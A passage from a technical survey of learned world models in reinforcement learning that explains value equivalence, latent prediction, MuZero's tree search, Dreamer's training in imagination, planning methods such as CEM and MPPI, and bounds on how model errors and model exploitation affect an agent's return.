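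where π supplies the action A and p supplies the next state S′. Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if T_π v comes out the same in both for every policy and every function in those sets. They have to agree on the expected reward plus discounted value, but they can disagree about which state comes next.

Suppose a delivery robot squeezes past a parked car. The next state is "clean" if the robot didn't touch the car and "scraped" if it scratched the door. From either state, the robot delivers its parcel on the next move, receives a reward of 10 and finishes, so both states have a value of 10. With γ = 0.9 and no reward for passing the car, the Bellman operator gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for either next state.

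Suppose the robot scrapes the car every time in the real environment. A model that predicts "clean" with certainty also gives 9, as does a model that gives each state a probability of one half, so both models are value equivalent to the real environment for this value function. An encoder could even give "clean" and "scraped" the same latent state and the robot would plan just as well, although the car's owner would want the model to distinguish them.

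The remedy is to add a function that treats the states differently, such as one that assigns 10 to "clean" and 0 to "scraped". The real environment now gives 0 and the model that predicts "clean" gives 9, so the two are no longer equivalent. Grimm and colleagues prove that the class of value-equivalent models shrinks as policies and functions are added, until only the true model is left. If the rewards are known, that takes a policy for each action and as many linearly independent functions as there are states. No ordinary reward imposes nearly that many constraints. A designer can preserve a particular distinction by making the reward or another predicted quantity depend on it, but has to think of the distinction beforehand.

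Ignoring such distinctions can be an advantage if only performance matters. In small tasks such as catching a falling object and balancing a pole, Grimm and colleagues found that models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to predict state transitions, especially when the models had little capacity. MuZero's policy target also forces it to distinguish states that call for different actions, but that doesn't help with the parked car, because the robot's best next move is the same either way.

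### Predicting the next latent state

MuZero never compares its predicted latent states with encodings of what really happened. TD-MPC2 does. Hansen and colleagues designed it for continuous control, where an action is a set of quantities, such as the force on each joint of a robot, instead of a choice between buttons. It has an encoder, a latent dynamics model, a reward predictor, a value predictor and a policy that suggests actions to the planner. For each step of a recorded sequence, the loss for the first four is

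‖z′ − sg(h(s′))‖² + CE(r̂, r) + CE(q̂, q)

where s′ is the real next observation, h is the encoder, z′ is the predicted next latent state and sg is the stop-gradient from DreamerV3's loss. The first term, called the consistency term, moves the prediction towards the encoding of what really came next. The other two are cross-entropies, which penalise the model for giving low probability to the correct reward and value. Later steps in the sequence count for less.

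TD-MPC2 learned 104 control tasks using the same settings for every task. It generally did better than DreamerV3, which was prone to numerical failures on tasks with a simulated dog. Hansen and colleagues also trained a single agent with 317 million parameters on 80 tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, still counts TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, but describes reliability in deployment as an open problem.

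The consistency term makes predicted and encoded latent states match, but it doesn't require the encoder to keep any particular information. If the encoder gives "clean" and "scraped" the same latent state, the prediction can still match it perfectly.

In the extreme case, called representation collapse, every observation gets the same latent state. DreamerV3's floor guards against this. In TD-MPC2, the reward and value terms discourage it, because varying rewards can't be predicted from a constant latent state. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), a family of models that Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, usually train without rewards, so they need another safeguard.

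V-JEPA 2 is a world model that has no decoder. Assran and colleagues trained its encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. During training, they hid patches of each clip, and a predictor had to output the encoder's representation of those patches instead of their pixels. The targets came from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights slowly followed those of the first. A stop-gradient prevented the training loss from directly changing the targets to match the predictions.

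This first stage involves no actions. In the second, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, with the arm's movements as actions. It predicts the representation of the next frame, and training penalises errors both one step ahead and after two steps of rollout. The representation is larger than the frame, with 16 × 16 × 1,408 numbers, or about 360,000, compared with about 197,000.

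The robot receives a picture of the goal and looks for actions that the model predicts will lead to a representation close to that of the picture. In two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, it picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a model trained to imitate demonstrations, succeeded in 15% and 10%. Each rate comes from only 20 trials, and people supplied pictures of the intermediate steps as well as the goal.

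Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Cosmos took four minutes per action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and never completed the cup or box task. The two models differ in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting pixels. Still, the difference in speed gives a designer who needs to evaluate hundreds of candidate actions a reason to avoid generating video for each one.

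Several successors appeared in 2026. Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026), in *V-JEPA 2.1*, changed the loss so that visible patches contribute as well as hidden ones, and raised the success rate for grasping with a real robot by 20 percentage points over V-JEPA 2-AC. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, simplified the safeguard against collapse. Their model has 15 million parameters, represents a frame with 192 numbers and trains its encoder and predictor together on two terms:

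L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ SIGReg(Z)

The second term in LeWorldModel's training loss projects a batch of latent states onto 1,024 random directions and tests whether the values along each direction follow a bell curve. An encoder that gave every frame the same latent state would fail all these tests. LeWorldModel did better than an earlier model with a large pretrained encoder on two of four control tasks and worse on the other two, while planning up to 48 times as fast.

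*AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) applies joint-embedding prediction to driving, and *LeWAM* (2026) trains one model both to predict latent states and to generate actions. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) uses LeWorldModel's method for robot planning. Its model reconstructs nothing, and the planner only compares predicted latent states with the goal's latent state.

### What researchers found inside MuZero

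Between 2021 and 2025, three groups examined what MuZero's latent states contain and how far its predictions can be trusted. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) used Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to escape a valley. The task's true state is only two numbers, the car's position and speed. They gave MuZero latent states of four or eight numbers and plotted them in three dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most.

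The plots showed that MuZero had recovered much of the true state space, although it had learned only from rewards and targets derived from them. It had also distorted that space so that states the car could move between easily were close together. De Vries and colleagues also traced one successful drive in two ways, by encoding each real observation and by encoding only the first and running the dynamics function from there. More worryingly, the two paths went through different regions of the latent space when they should have coincided. A penalty on the distance between them brought them closer and sped up learning in Mountain Car, but didn't help in the pole-balancing task.

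An inaccurate latent state could still give the right value, so *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared the total reward that the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total that the real environment gave. The study trained 80 agents on pole balancing, landing a spacecraft and Breakout. The error was close to zero for one or two steps but grew steadily with the number of steps, even when the actions came from MuZero's own policy and the rollout was no longer than those used in training.

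MuZero's model was less accurate on unfamiliar behaviour. Jinke He and colleagues tried every possible sequence of four or eight actions and found that the model's error was larger for sequences MuZero was less likely to choose. In pole balancing and spacecraft landing, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits planning, because a search can't identify a better policy if the model evaluates it inaccurately.

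He and colleagues found that planning failed completely in Breakout and spacecraft landing when they stopped the learned policy from guiding the search. With the policy's guidance, the search mostly tried actions that MuZero already favoured, and the model was more accurate for those actions. Their test was harsher than normal play because they also replaced the value network with random rollouts in the model. Still, the results suggest that MuZero plays well partly because it seldom relies on its model in unfamiliar situations.

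In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder together with MuZero to turn its latent states into pictures. They did this for Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Pong, Breakout and Ms. Pacman. In the Atari games they also added a loss that tied predicted latent states to encoded ones, so the agent was not quite the original MuZero.

The decoded boards were mostly accurate, but the decoder blurred the ball in Pong and the ghosts in Ms. Pacman. Predictions in the Atari games stayed close to the real frames for five steps, the rollout length used in training, but drifted badly in long rollouts. In all five games, the decoder did poorly on latent states for positions from early in training that the finished agent no longer reached. In Gomoku, the search continued past the end of the game, and the decoder turned these impossible positions into blurred boards, but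 the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten steps after the end.

Guei and colleagues found two ways the search could tolerate such errors. In Go, some predicted values were too high and others too low, so averaging them over many positions removed much of the error. In Pong, averaging made no difference, but the error stayed within a narrow range. If all the values are too high by a similar amount, the best action still has the highest value. Neither effect is guaranteed. With thousands of simulated steps per move, play improved in the board games and stayed the same in Pong, but got worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman.

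### Can a later decoder restore the picture?

MuZero has no decoder, so a person overseeing it has to work from its predicted rewards, values and action probabilities. With V-JEPA 2-AC, the overseer gets the distance between the representation the model predicts and the representation of the goal. These numbers rank the candidate plans but don't describe what the model predicts will happen. For the robot beside the parked car, the overseer would see a value of 9 whether or not the model had predicted a scratch.

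Researchers have more recently tried to recover a description from joint-embedding models after training. Maes and colleagues trained a decoder for LeWorldModel without letting its errors influence the encoder. From 192 numbers, the decoder reproduced the general scene of a robot arm and a cube, including in rollouts. It did not reproduce finer details such as the angle of the gripper, which someone might need to check whether the robot is about to drop the cube.

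They also trained probes, small networks that each read one physical quantity from the latent state. In a task where the agent pushes a block, the correlation between the block's true angle and the probe's estimate was 0.90 for a linear probe and 0.99 for a nonlinear one. A checking program could use such an estimate without a picture, but someone has to decide in advance which quantities to probe and collect examples of each. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (2026) uses a less targeted method, a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's internal numbers as a longer list in which only a few are active at a time, in the hope that each stands for something a person can recognise.

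All these methods can recover only what the encoder kept. If the encoder gives "clean" and "scraped" the same latent state, a decoder trained on squared error will output the average of the two images. If one robot in ten had scraped the car in the training data, the picture would show a scratch at a tenth of its real strength. In a model like MuZero, de Vries and colleagues found that the predicted latent states lie away from the encoded ones, so a decoder trained on encoded observations may also produce nonsense during a rollout. A consistency term, as in TD-MPC2 or LeWorldModel, reduces that risk.

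Training the decoder along with the rest of the model looks safer, and in Guei and colleagues' experiments it did little harm to the agent's scores. MuZero averaged 19.7 points in Pong with a decoder and 20.1 without, and the decoder raised its score in Ms. Pacman while lowering it slightly in Breakout. But joint training doesn't guarantee a complete picture. In Breakout, where the player has to hit a ball with a paddle, the agent averaged 359 points even though its decoder failed to show the ball.

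## How does an agent use its world model to choose actions?

An agent can use its world model when choosing an action or earlier, during training. In decision-time planning, the agent runs the model before each move, compares the predicted results of candidate actions and takes the most promising one. A Pong player that plans this way would predict where the ball goes after "up" and after "down" before moving its paddle. With training in imagination, the agent's policy is trained on rollouts from the model and can later choose actions without further rollouts. A Pong player trained this way would have played thousands of imagined rallies beforehand and would move straight away.

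### Searching for a good sequence of actions

PlaNet, a predecessor of Dreamer, relies entirely on planning. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, gave it a world model that predicts rewards, but no policy network and no value network. At every step, PlaNet chooses its action by a search called the cross-entropy method (CEM):

1. For each of the next 12 actions, start with a bell curve of mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
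2. Draw 1,000 action sequences from these curves.
3. Roll out each sequence in the latent dynamics model and add up the predicted rewards.
4. Keep the 100 sequences with the highest totals, and refit the mean and standard deviation of each curve to them.
5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, carry out the mean of the first action.

Suppose a robot needs a single steering angle and the program draws five candidates: −1.2, −0.4, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.6. The model predicts returns of 1, 3, 6, 8 and 5. The program keeps the best two, 0.3 and 0.9, and fits a new curve to them with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The next round of candidates therefore falls mostly between 0 and 1.2.

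PlaNet carries out only the first action of its plan, then takes in a new observation and searches for a new plan. Engineers call this model predictive control. If a prediction about step 10 is bad, the agent can still correct it nine times before getting there. Each decision requires 10 × 1,000 × 12 = 120,000 predicted steps. This is practical because PlaNet predicts rewards directly from latent states and never decodes the rollouts into images.

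Hafner and colleagues tested PlaNet on six simulated control tasks, such as swinging up a pole and making a two-legged figure walk, each scored out of 1,000. After 1,000 episodes of training per task, PlaNet averaged 816. D4PG, a strong model-free agent, averaged 881 after 100,000 episodes. When PlaNet's planner used the true simulator instead of the learned model, it averaged 880, so errors in the model lowered its average score by about 64 points.

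The planner itself also limited performance. In a task where a mechanical finger spins an object, planning with the true simulator scored 825, below D4PG's 985. One likely reason is that PlaNet ignores rewards more than 12 steps ahead. With this planner, a delivery robot rewarded only on arrival and still 20 steps from its destination would predict zero reward for every candidate plan and have no basis for choosing among them.

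### A short plan with a value at the end

TD-MPC2 deals with this by adding a learned estimate of everything that comes after the plan. It scores a sequence of H actions by

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹rᴴ₋₁ + γᴴQ(zᴴ, aᴴ)

where Q is the value predictor's estimate of the return from the last predicted latent state and action onwards. H is only 3. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot receives no reward in the next three steps whichever way it turns. If turning left ends with a Q of 10 and turning right with a Q of 8, the two plans score 0.729 × 10 = 7.29 and 0.729 × 8 = 5.83, so the robot turns left. Almost everything the planner has about the distant future is in that one number.

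The search, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), is a relative of CEM. It updates its curves with a weighted average in which candidates with higher predicted returns count for more. Hansen and colleagues also start each search from the previous plan, shifted by one step, whereas PlaNet discards its old plan to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre one. Some of TD-MPC2's candidates come from its learned policy, so the search starts with some sensible sequences. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) estimate that the search takes 9,216 predicted steps per decision (512 candidates × 6 rounds × 3 steps).

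A planner is only useful once its model is reasonably accurate. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022), which introduced the first version of TD-MPC, therefore starts training with a planning horizon of one step and gradually lengthens it, so that the early model's errors don't dominate the plans.

Much of TD-MPC2's performance comes from planning. When Spieler and Behnke let its policy act without planning, the mean score on one set of simulated control tasks fell from 657 to 367, and the success rate on a set of robot-arm tasks fell from 67% to 38%. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports a similar gap and narrows it by training the policy to imitate the planner.

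The gap can also affect what the agent learns. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) explains that TD-MPC's planner chooses the actions that go into the training data, but the targets for the value network are computed as if the policy chose the next action. The planner then uses the same value network to score the ends of its plans, so an error in the values can influence which experience the agent collects next. The paper's remedy is to lower the value at the end of a plan when several value networks disagree about it.

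### Tree search

CEM and MPPI suit continuous actions, such as steering angles. Hansen and colleagues describe extending TD-MPC2 to a fixed list of actions as an open problem. MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search for games with such lists, including Pong, chess and Go.

The root of the tree is the latent state that MuZero computes from the observations so far. Each branch stands for an action and leads to a predicted latent state. For every branch, the program stores the number of visits (N), the average return it has found there (Q, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1) and the probability that the policy network gives to the action (P). Schrittwieser and colleagues divide each simulation into three stages:

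1. Selection: starting from the root, the program repeatedly follows the branch with the highest score until it reaches one it has not explored.
2. Expansion: the dynamics function predicts the reward and the latent state at the end of that branch. The prediction function then supplies a value for the new state and probabilities for the actions available from it.
3. Backup: the program adds the discounted value of the new state to the discounted rewards along the path, then updates Q and N for each branch it followed.

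In searches of the size MuZero uses, the score is very nearly

Q + 1.25 × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

where the total covers all the branches leading from the same state. The second part is large for actions that the policy favours or that the search has rarely tried. Suppose MuZero has run nine simulations from a position in Pong:

| Action | N | Q | P | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 + 0.31 = 0.91 |
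| Down | 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 + 0.28 = 0.68 |
| No movement | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 + 0.375 = 0.875 |

The tenth simulation follows "up". If this leaves the average for "up" at 0.6, the extra visit lowers its score to 0.88, while the score for "no movement" rises to just under 0.90. The eleventh simulation therefore tries "no movement".

When the search ends, MuZero picks an action at random, weighted by visit count. Early in training, actions with 30, 15 and 5 visits have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Later in training, MuZero raises the counts to the fourth power before using them as weights, which increases the first action's probability to about 94%.

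MuZero ran 50 simulations per decision in Atari games and 800 in board games. Each simulation adds at most one new predicted step, so the search takes far less computation than CEM. In Go, MuZero kept improving with search times of up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. In Atari games, the gains from more search were much smaller and levelled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero still played Atari well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network alone.

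Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that by the end of training the policy has absorbed the benefits of the search, which is plausible because the policy is trained to match the search's visit counts. In Ms. Pacman, MuZero learned an effective policy with only six simulations per move during training, fewer than the game's eight actions. They also trained the same network on Ms. Pacman using Q-learning, a model-free method, without search, and it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. In Atari games, then, MuZero's search seems to matter more for training the policy than for choosing moves after training.

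### Practising inside the model

DreamerV3 uses its world model's predictions only for training. It has two other networks, an actor and a critic, that take the latent state as input. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return the actor will obtain from that state on.

A training rollout begins with a moment from recorded play, which the encoder has turned into a latent state. The actor picks an action, the world model predicts the next latent state and the reward, and the cycle repeats. Hafner and colleagues give the rollout length as 16 steps in their text and 15 in their table of settings, which agree if the starting state counts as one of the 16. In Pong, this is about a second of play, so many rollouts end before either player scores.

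The critic therefore has to stand in for the rest of the game, as Q does at the end of TD-MPC2's plans. But the critic's estimates are poor early in training, while rewards predicted many steps ahead depend on a long chain of model predictions. The lambda-return blends the two:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ((1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁)

Here rₜ is the reward that follows the action at step t, and vₜ₊₁ is the critic's value for the next state. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the result depends on the rest of the rollout. The program works backwards from the end of the rollout, where R is the critic's value.

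Take a rollout of two actions with γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5. The predicted rewards are 0 and then 1, and the critic gives values of 1 and then 2 to the two states that follow. The return at the end is 2, so

R₂ = 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2) = 2.8

R₁ = 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2.8) = 1.71

With λ = 0, the first return would use only the next reward and the critic's next value, giving 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. With λ = 1, it would use both rewards and only the final value, giving 0 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 2.52. The blended return of 1.71 is halfway between them. DreamerV3 sets λ to 0.95 and γ to 0.997, so it relies heavily on the rollout. It also multiplies everything after rₜ by the continue predictor's output, which removes later rewards once the episode has ended.

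Papers index the value differently. Hafner and colleagues write vₜ where the formula above has vₜ₊₁, so anyone implementing a paper's formula has to check which state the value belongs to.

The critic learns to predict these returns, and the actor learns from the difference between the return and the critic's estimate. If the critic had estimated the first state's value at 1.5, the return of 1.71 would be 0.21 higher than that estimate, and training would make the chosen action more likely. A negative difference would make it less likely. A small bonus for randomness keeps the actor trying different actions.

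The same bonus has to work in a game with rewards of 1 and in one with rewards of 1,000, so DreamerV3 divides the differences by the spread of returns, measured from the 5th to the 95th percentile. It does this only when the spread is greater than 1, because dividing by a tiny spread would magnify noise in games where the agent has found hardly any reward.

When DreamerV3 plays the real game, it chooses actions without rolling out its world model to predict what comes next. The encoder and sequence model update the latent state, the actor outputs action probabilities, and the program samples an action from them. An overseer who wants a predicted future therefore has to generate one separately.

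### What DreamerV3 achieved

Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 with the same settings on all of the 150-plus tasks and compared it with specialised agents and with PPO, a widely used model-free method. DreamerV3 did substantially better than PPO in every group of tasks. On a set of 3D maze tasks, it scored higher after 100 million frames than two earlier agents did after a billion.

On the 57 Atari games, DreamerV3 did better overall than MuZero with the same 200 million frames and a fraction of the computation, but results varied widely between games. MuZero scored 799 in Breakout to DreamerV3's 384, while DreamerV3 scored 24,010 in James Bond to MuZero's 14,872. Scores in Pong were nearly the same, with MuZero one point above DreamerV3 and PPO one point below it.

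The best-known result is DreamerV3 finding diamonds in Minecraft. To get a diamond, a player has to obtain a series of items, from logs to a stone pickaxe to an iron pickaxe, and then find a diamond deep underground. Experienced people take about 20 minutes. DreamerV3 had no human demonstrations. It received a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each of 12 items in an episode, plus tiny rewards for health. It was the first agent to find diamonds under these conditions.

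All of the DreamerV3 agents that Hafner and colleagues trained found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, but at the end of training only 0.4% of episodes included one. DreamerV3's average return was 9.1, compared with 7.1 for the best of three model-free agents, none of which found a diamond. The agents also had simpler controls than a human Minecraft player. They could craft an item with a single command, and a setting made blocks easier to break.

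### Learning from recordings alone

DreamerV3 needed about 1,400 hours of its own play to learn this. A half-trained robot could do real damage in that time, so Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 without letting it play the game until the final test. After the world model learned from recorded human play, training continued in two more phases.

In the first of these, the model learned to copy human actions and to predict rewards for 20 small tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a stick. In the second, the policy trained on imagined rollouts, each starting from a recorded situation. It learned from lambda-returns as in DreamerV3, with two changes. Its updates used only the sign of the difference between return and value, so that tasks with large returns would not dominate. They also penalised the policy for moving away from the one that copied people, which kept it close to reasonable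 behaviour.

The final test consisted of 1,000 hour-long episodes in new random worlds, with ordinary mouse and keyboard controls. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained an item:

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, trained on 270,000 hours of web video | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copying human play, from scratch | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Copying human play, starting from Gemma 3 | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0 |
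| Dreamer 4 before practice in imagination | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0 |
| Dreamer 4 | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

VPT is an earlier Minecraft agent from OpenAI, and Gemma 3 is a pretrained model from Google that handles text and images. The last two rows isolate the effect of training in imagination. This training made little difference to the success rate for the stone pickaxe, but raised the rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0%. Successful episodes also became faster, and the average time to get the iron pickaxe fell from 17.0 minutes to 13.3. The success rate for diamonds is seven episodes in a thousand, which is too low to measure precisely.

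Pretraining the world model to predict video improved the policy more than practice in imagination did. Copying human play from scratch produced an iron pickaxe in 0.6% of episodes, but this rose to 16.9% when copying started from the pretrained world model, before the policy had practised on any rollouts.

Dreamer 4 also had help with its long-term strategy. It learned how to carry out small tasks, but during the test it was given them in a fixed order from a list written by the researchers, from mining ten logs to mining a diamond. The version that only copied people made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of episodes with task input and 0.1% without any.

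Dreamer 4's 0.7% and DreamerV3's 0.4% are not directly comparable. Dreamer 4's episodes were twice as long, and it learned from human recordings, but its controls were harder and it did not practice in the game.

### Combining a trained policy with planning

A trained policy takes little compute to run, but it can't re-evaluate a decision in an unfamiliar situation. A planner can, but this requires thousands of predictions. Dream-MPC starts from the actions the policy proposes and uses the world model to improve them slightly.

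At each step, the policy produces five sequences of three actions by acting inside the world model. The program blends these with the actions it planned at the previous step. Because the world model is a neural network, the program can calculate how a small change to each action would alter the predicted return. It adjusts all the actions once in the direction that increases this return, then carries out the first action of the best sequence. Each sequence's score includes a penalty when the estimates of several value networks differ, which makes the program less likely to choose an action because of one network's error.

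Dream-MPC takes 5 × 3 = 15 predicted steps per adjustment, compared with MPPI's 9,216. But on a fast desktop graphics card, Spieler and Behnke measured 18.2 milliseconds per decision for Dream-MPC and 18.8 for MPPI on a simple task. The times were probably so close because MPPI can evaluate its candidates in parallel.

How well Dream-MPC works depends largely on the quality of the policy. With the strong policy from *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, it raised the mean score across 24 simulated tasks by 20.5% over that method's own planner. With TD-MPC2's weaker policy, it scored 433 on the control tasks, compared with 367 for the policy alone and 657 for the MPPI planner. Planning can also make a good policy worse. In a button-pressing task, the stronger policy succeeded every time by itself but only 67% of the time with Dream-MPC.

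Spieler and Behnke also added their planner to the original 2020 version of Dreamer, which normally acts without looking ahead. They compared it with a CEM planner that used the same kind of model and also drew on a policy:

| Task | Dreamer | Dreamer with Dream-MPC | CEM with a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a two-part arm | 134 | 147 | 12 |
| Running (cheetah) | 751 | 836 | 674 |
| Hopping | 182 | 298 | 43 |
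| Running (two-legged walker) | 575 | 632 | 638 |

Dream-MPC improved the average on all four tasks, although the improvement on the first is small compared with the variation between runs. CEM did worse than plain Dreamer on three of the four, so looking ahead does not always help. These averages come from only three training runs per method.

### From simulators to robots

All of these scores come from games and simulators, and the evidence from real robots is more limited. V-JEPA 2-AC planned successfully for a real arm but needed 16 seconds per action. Hafner and colleagues trained a version of Dreamer 4's world model on 180 hours of robot video. People could steer the imagined arm to pick up objects or flip a bowl, but the experiment tested the model's predictions and did not include a policy controlling a real arm.

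Speed is one obstacle, since a robot has to decide many times per second, often on a much smaller processor than a desktop graphics card. Safety is another, and Hansen and colleagues warn that giving a learned model unconstrained control of a physical robot can lead to catastrophic failures unless there are additional safety checks.

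## How wrong are learned world models, and how do the errors affect the agent?

A world model that predicts the next frame almost correctly can be badly wrong fifty frames later, because each prediction in a rollout becomes the input for the next one. Suppose a model of Pong adds an error of one pixel to the ball's position at every step. If earlier errors carry over unchanged, the ball can be ten pixels off after ten steps. If each step also increases the existing error by 20%, the ball can be about 26 pixels off after ten steps. If each step instead halves the existing error, the total never reaches two pixels.

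A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. In the three cases above it is 1, 1.2 and 0.5. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, when the constant, L, is above 1, the error after H steps can grow roughly like εLᴴ/(L − 1), where ε is the one-step error. The stretching also varies within a game. While the ball is in flight, a one-pixel error stays the same size, but at the edge of the paddle it determines whether the ball comes back. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* lists such sudden changes, hidden information and branching futures as reasons long rollouts are brittle. It concludes that several remedies help but none removes the problem.

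How quickly a world model's error grows over a rollout varies between models and tasks. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four world models in controlled test environments. MoSim was fairly accurate over short horizons, but its error grew exponentially as the rollouts got longer, perhaps because it computes each state from the previous one alone. The errors of the other three grew more slowly. In a task with a spinning object, the error fell towards the end, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

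### How much return can an error cost?

An error in the ball's position matters to the agent only if it affects the return. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, derived a limit on this effect that separates errors in predicted rewards from errors in predicted states. Let ε_rew be the largest error the reward predictor makes in any situation, and ε_dyn the largest distance between a predicted next state and the real one. A policy's return in the model then differs from its return in the real environment by at most

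ε_rew / (1 − γ) + ε_dyn × γL_r(1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))]

The formula contains three Lipschitz constants:

- L_f, the dynamics constant, limits how much the next state can change per unit of change in the current state and action.
- L_r, the reward constant, does the same for the reward.
- L_π, the policy constant, limits how much the chosen action can change per unit of change in the state.

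Take γ = 0.9, L_f = 0.5, L_π = 0.5 and L_r = 1. The reward error is multiplied by 1/0.1 = 10, which is the sum 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … over all future steps. The dynamics error is multiplied by

(0.9 × 1 × 1.5) / (0.1 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.5)) = 1.35 / 0.0325 ≈ 41.5

The second factor is larger because an error in the state persists. It also changes the agent's action, so an error of 1 in the state becomes an error of 1.5 in the input to the next prediction. The dynamics halve this to 0.75, and the model then adds a new one-step error. The error in the state can grow to as much as four times the one-step error, and it affects the reward at every step. If both one-step errors are 0.01, the return can be off by 0.1 + 0.415, or about 0.52.

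The result is very sensitive to the dynamics constant, L_f. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the factor from 41.5 to about 245. At 0.75 the formula no longer applies, because it requires γL_f(1 + L_π) to be below 1. Pong fails this condition in practice, because two balls a pixel apart in free flight are still a pixel apart at the next step, so L_f is at least 1. With L_f that large and γ = 0.99, the condition would hold only if the player's paddle hardly reacted to the ball.

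Timor and colleagues tested the bound on 525 combinations of task, policy and flawed model, all with deterministic dynamics. It always held but was usually very loose. In the median case, it was 29 times the real difference in return on a standard family of control problems and 286 times on artificial ones. A few cases came within 0.1% of the bound, so no smaller general bound would be safe under the same assumptions. The bound is more useful for seeing which errors matter than for predicting an agent's return.

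Timor and colleagues also found that, in a small artificial environment, ten times as much data reduced the reward error by about 89% but the dynamics error by only 22%. This may be because a reward is a single number, while a state consists of many. They proved that random errors in the rewards average out over many rollouts, but systematic errors don't. If a reward predictor always overrates one kind of situation, more rollouts won't correct the error and will further train the policy to reach that situation.

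### When the policy exploits the errors

Training a policy in a learned world model changes the policy to raise its predicted reward. If an error in the model makes the predicted reward for some behaviour too high, training will push the policy towards that behaviour just as it would if the prediction were accurate. This is called model exploitation, where the policy gains predicted reward that it would not receive in the real environment.

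In Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment, the first controllers exploited errors in the memory model, M. They found ways of moving that kept the monsters in M from shooting any fireballs during some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, the player could move in a way that made it vanish, which doesn't work in the real game. The controller also received M's hidden state as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

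Their remedy was to raise M's temperature, a setting that controls how often it samples less likely outcomes. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game, where a round lasts at most 2,100 steps and a random player survives for 210:

| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
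| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the model never shot fireballs, whatever the player did. The controller trained there survived almost every round in the model but did worse than random play in the real game. Raising the temperature added randomness, which brought the fireballs back and made tricks that depended on the model's exact responses unreliable. Too much randomness made the model so hard that the controller learned less. Ranking the controllers by their scores in the model would have put the worst one first, so Ha and Schmidhuber had to test them in the real game to find the best temperature.

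*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it predicts a higher return for some policy A than for another policy B, when B has the higher return in the real environment. The paper proves that, if the agent can choose from all policies that depend on the current state, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same return. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent this.

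The theorem counts even tiny reversals, so it says little about how much harm to expect. The paper therefore also asks when a model can be sure to avoid reversals larger than some tolerance, ε. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states in any situation. Reversals larger than ε are impossible if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

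H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, this gives (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps. An agent with γ = 0.9 has an effective horizon of 10 and is safe in this sense. DreamerV3's γ of 0.997 corresponds to a horizon of 333, and the same guarantee would require a model that misplaces at most about one part in 110,000 of its probability. A model learned from images is unlikely to be that accurate. The proofs cover only environments with finitely many states and actions, and an agent without the guarantee may still do well.

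### Ensembles, penalties and short rollouts

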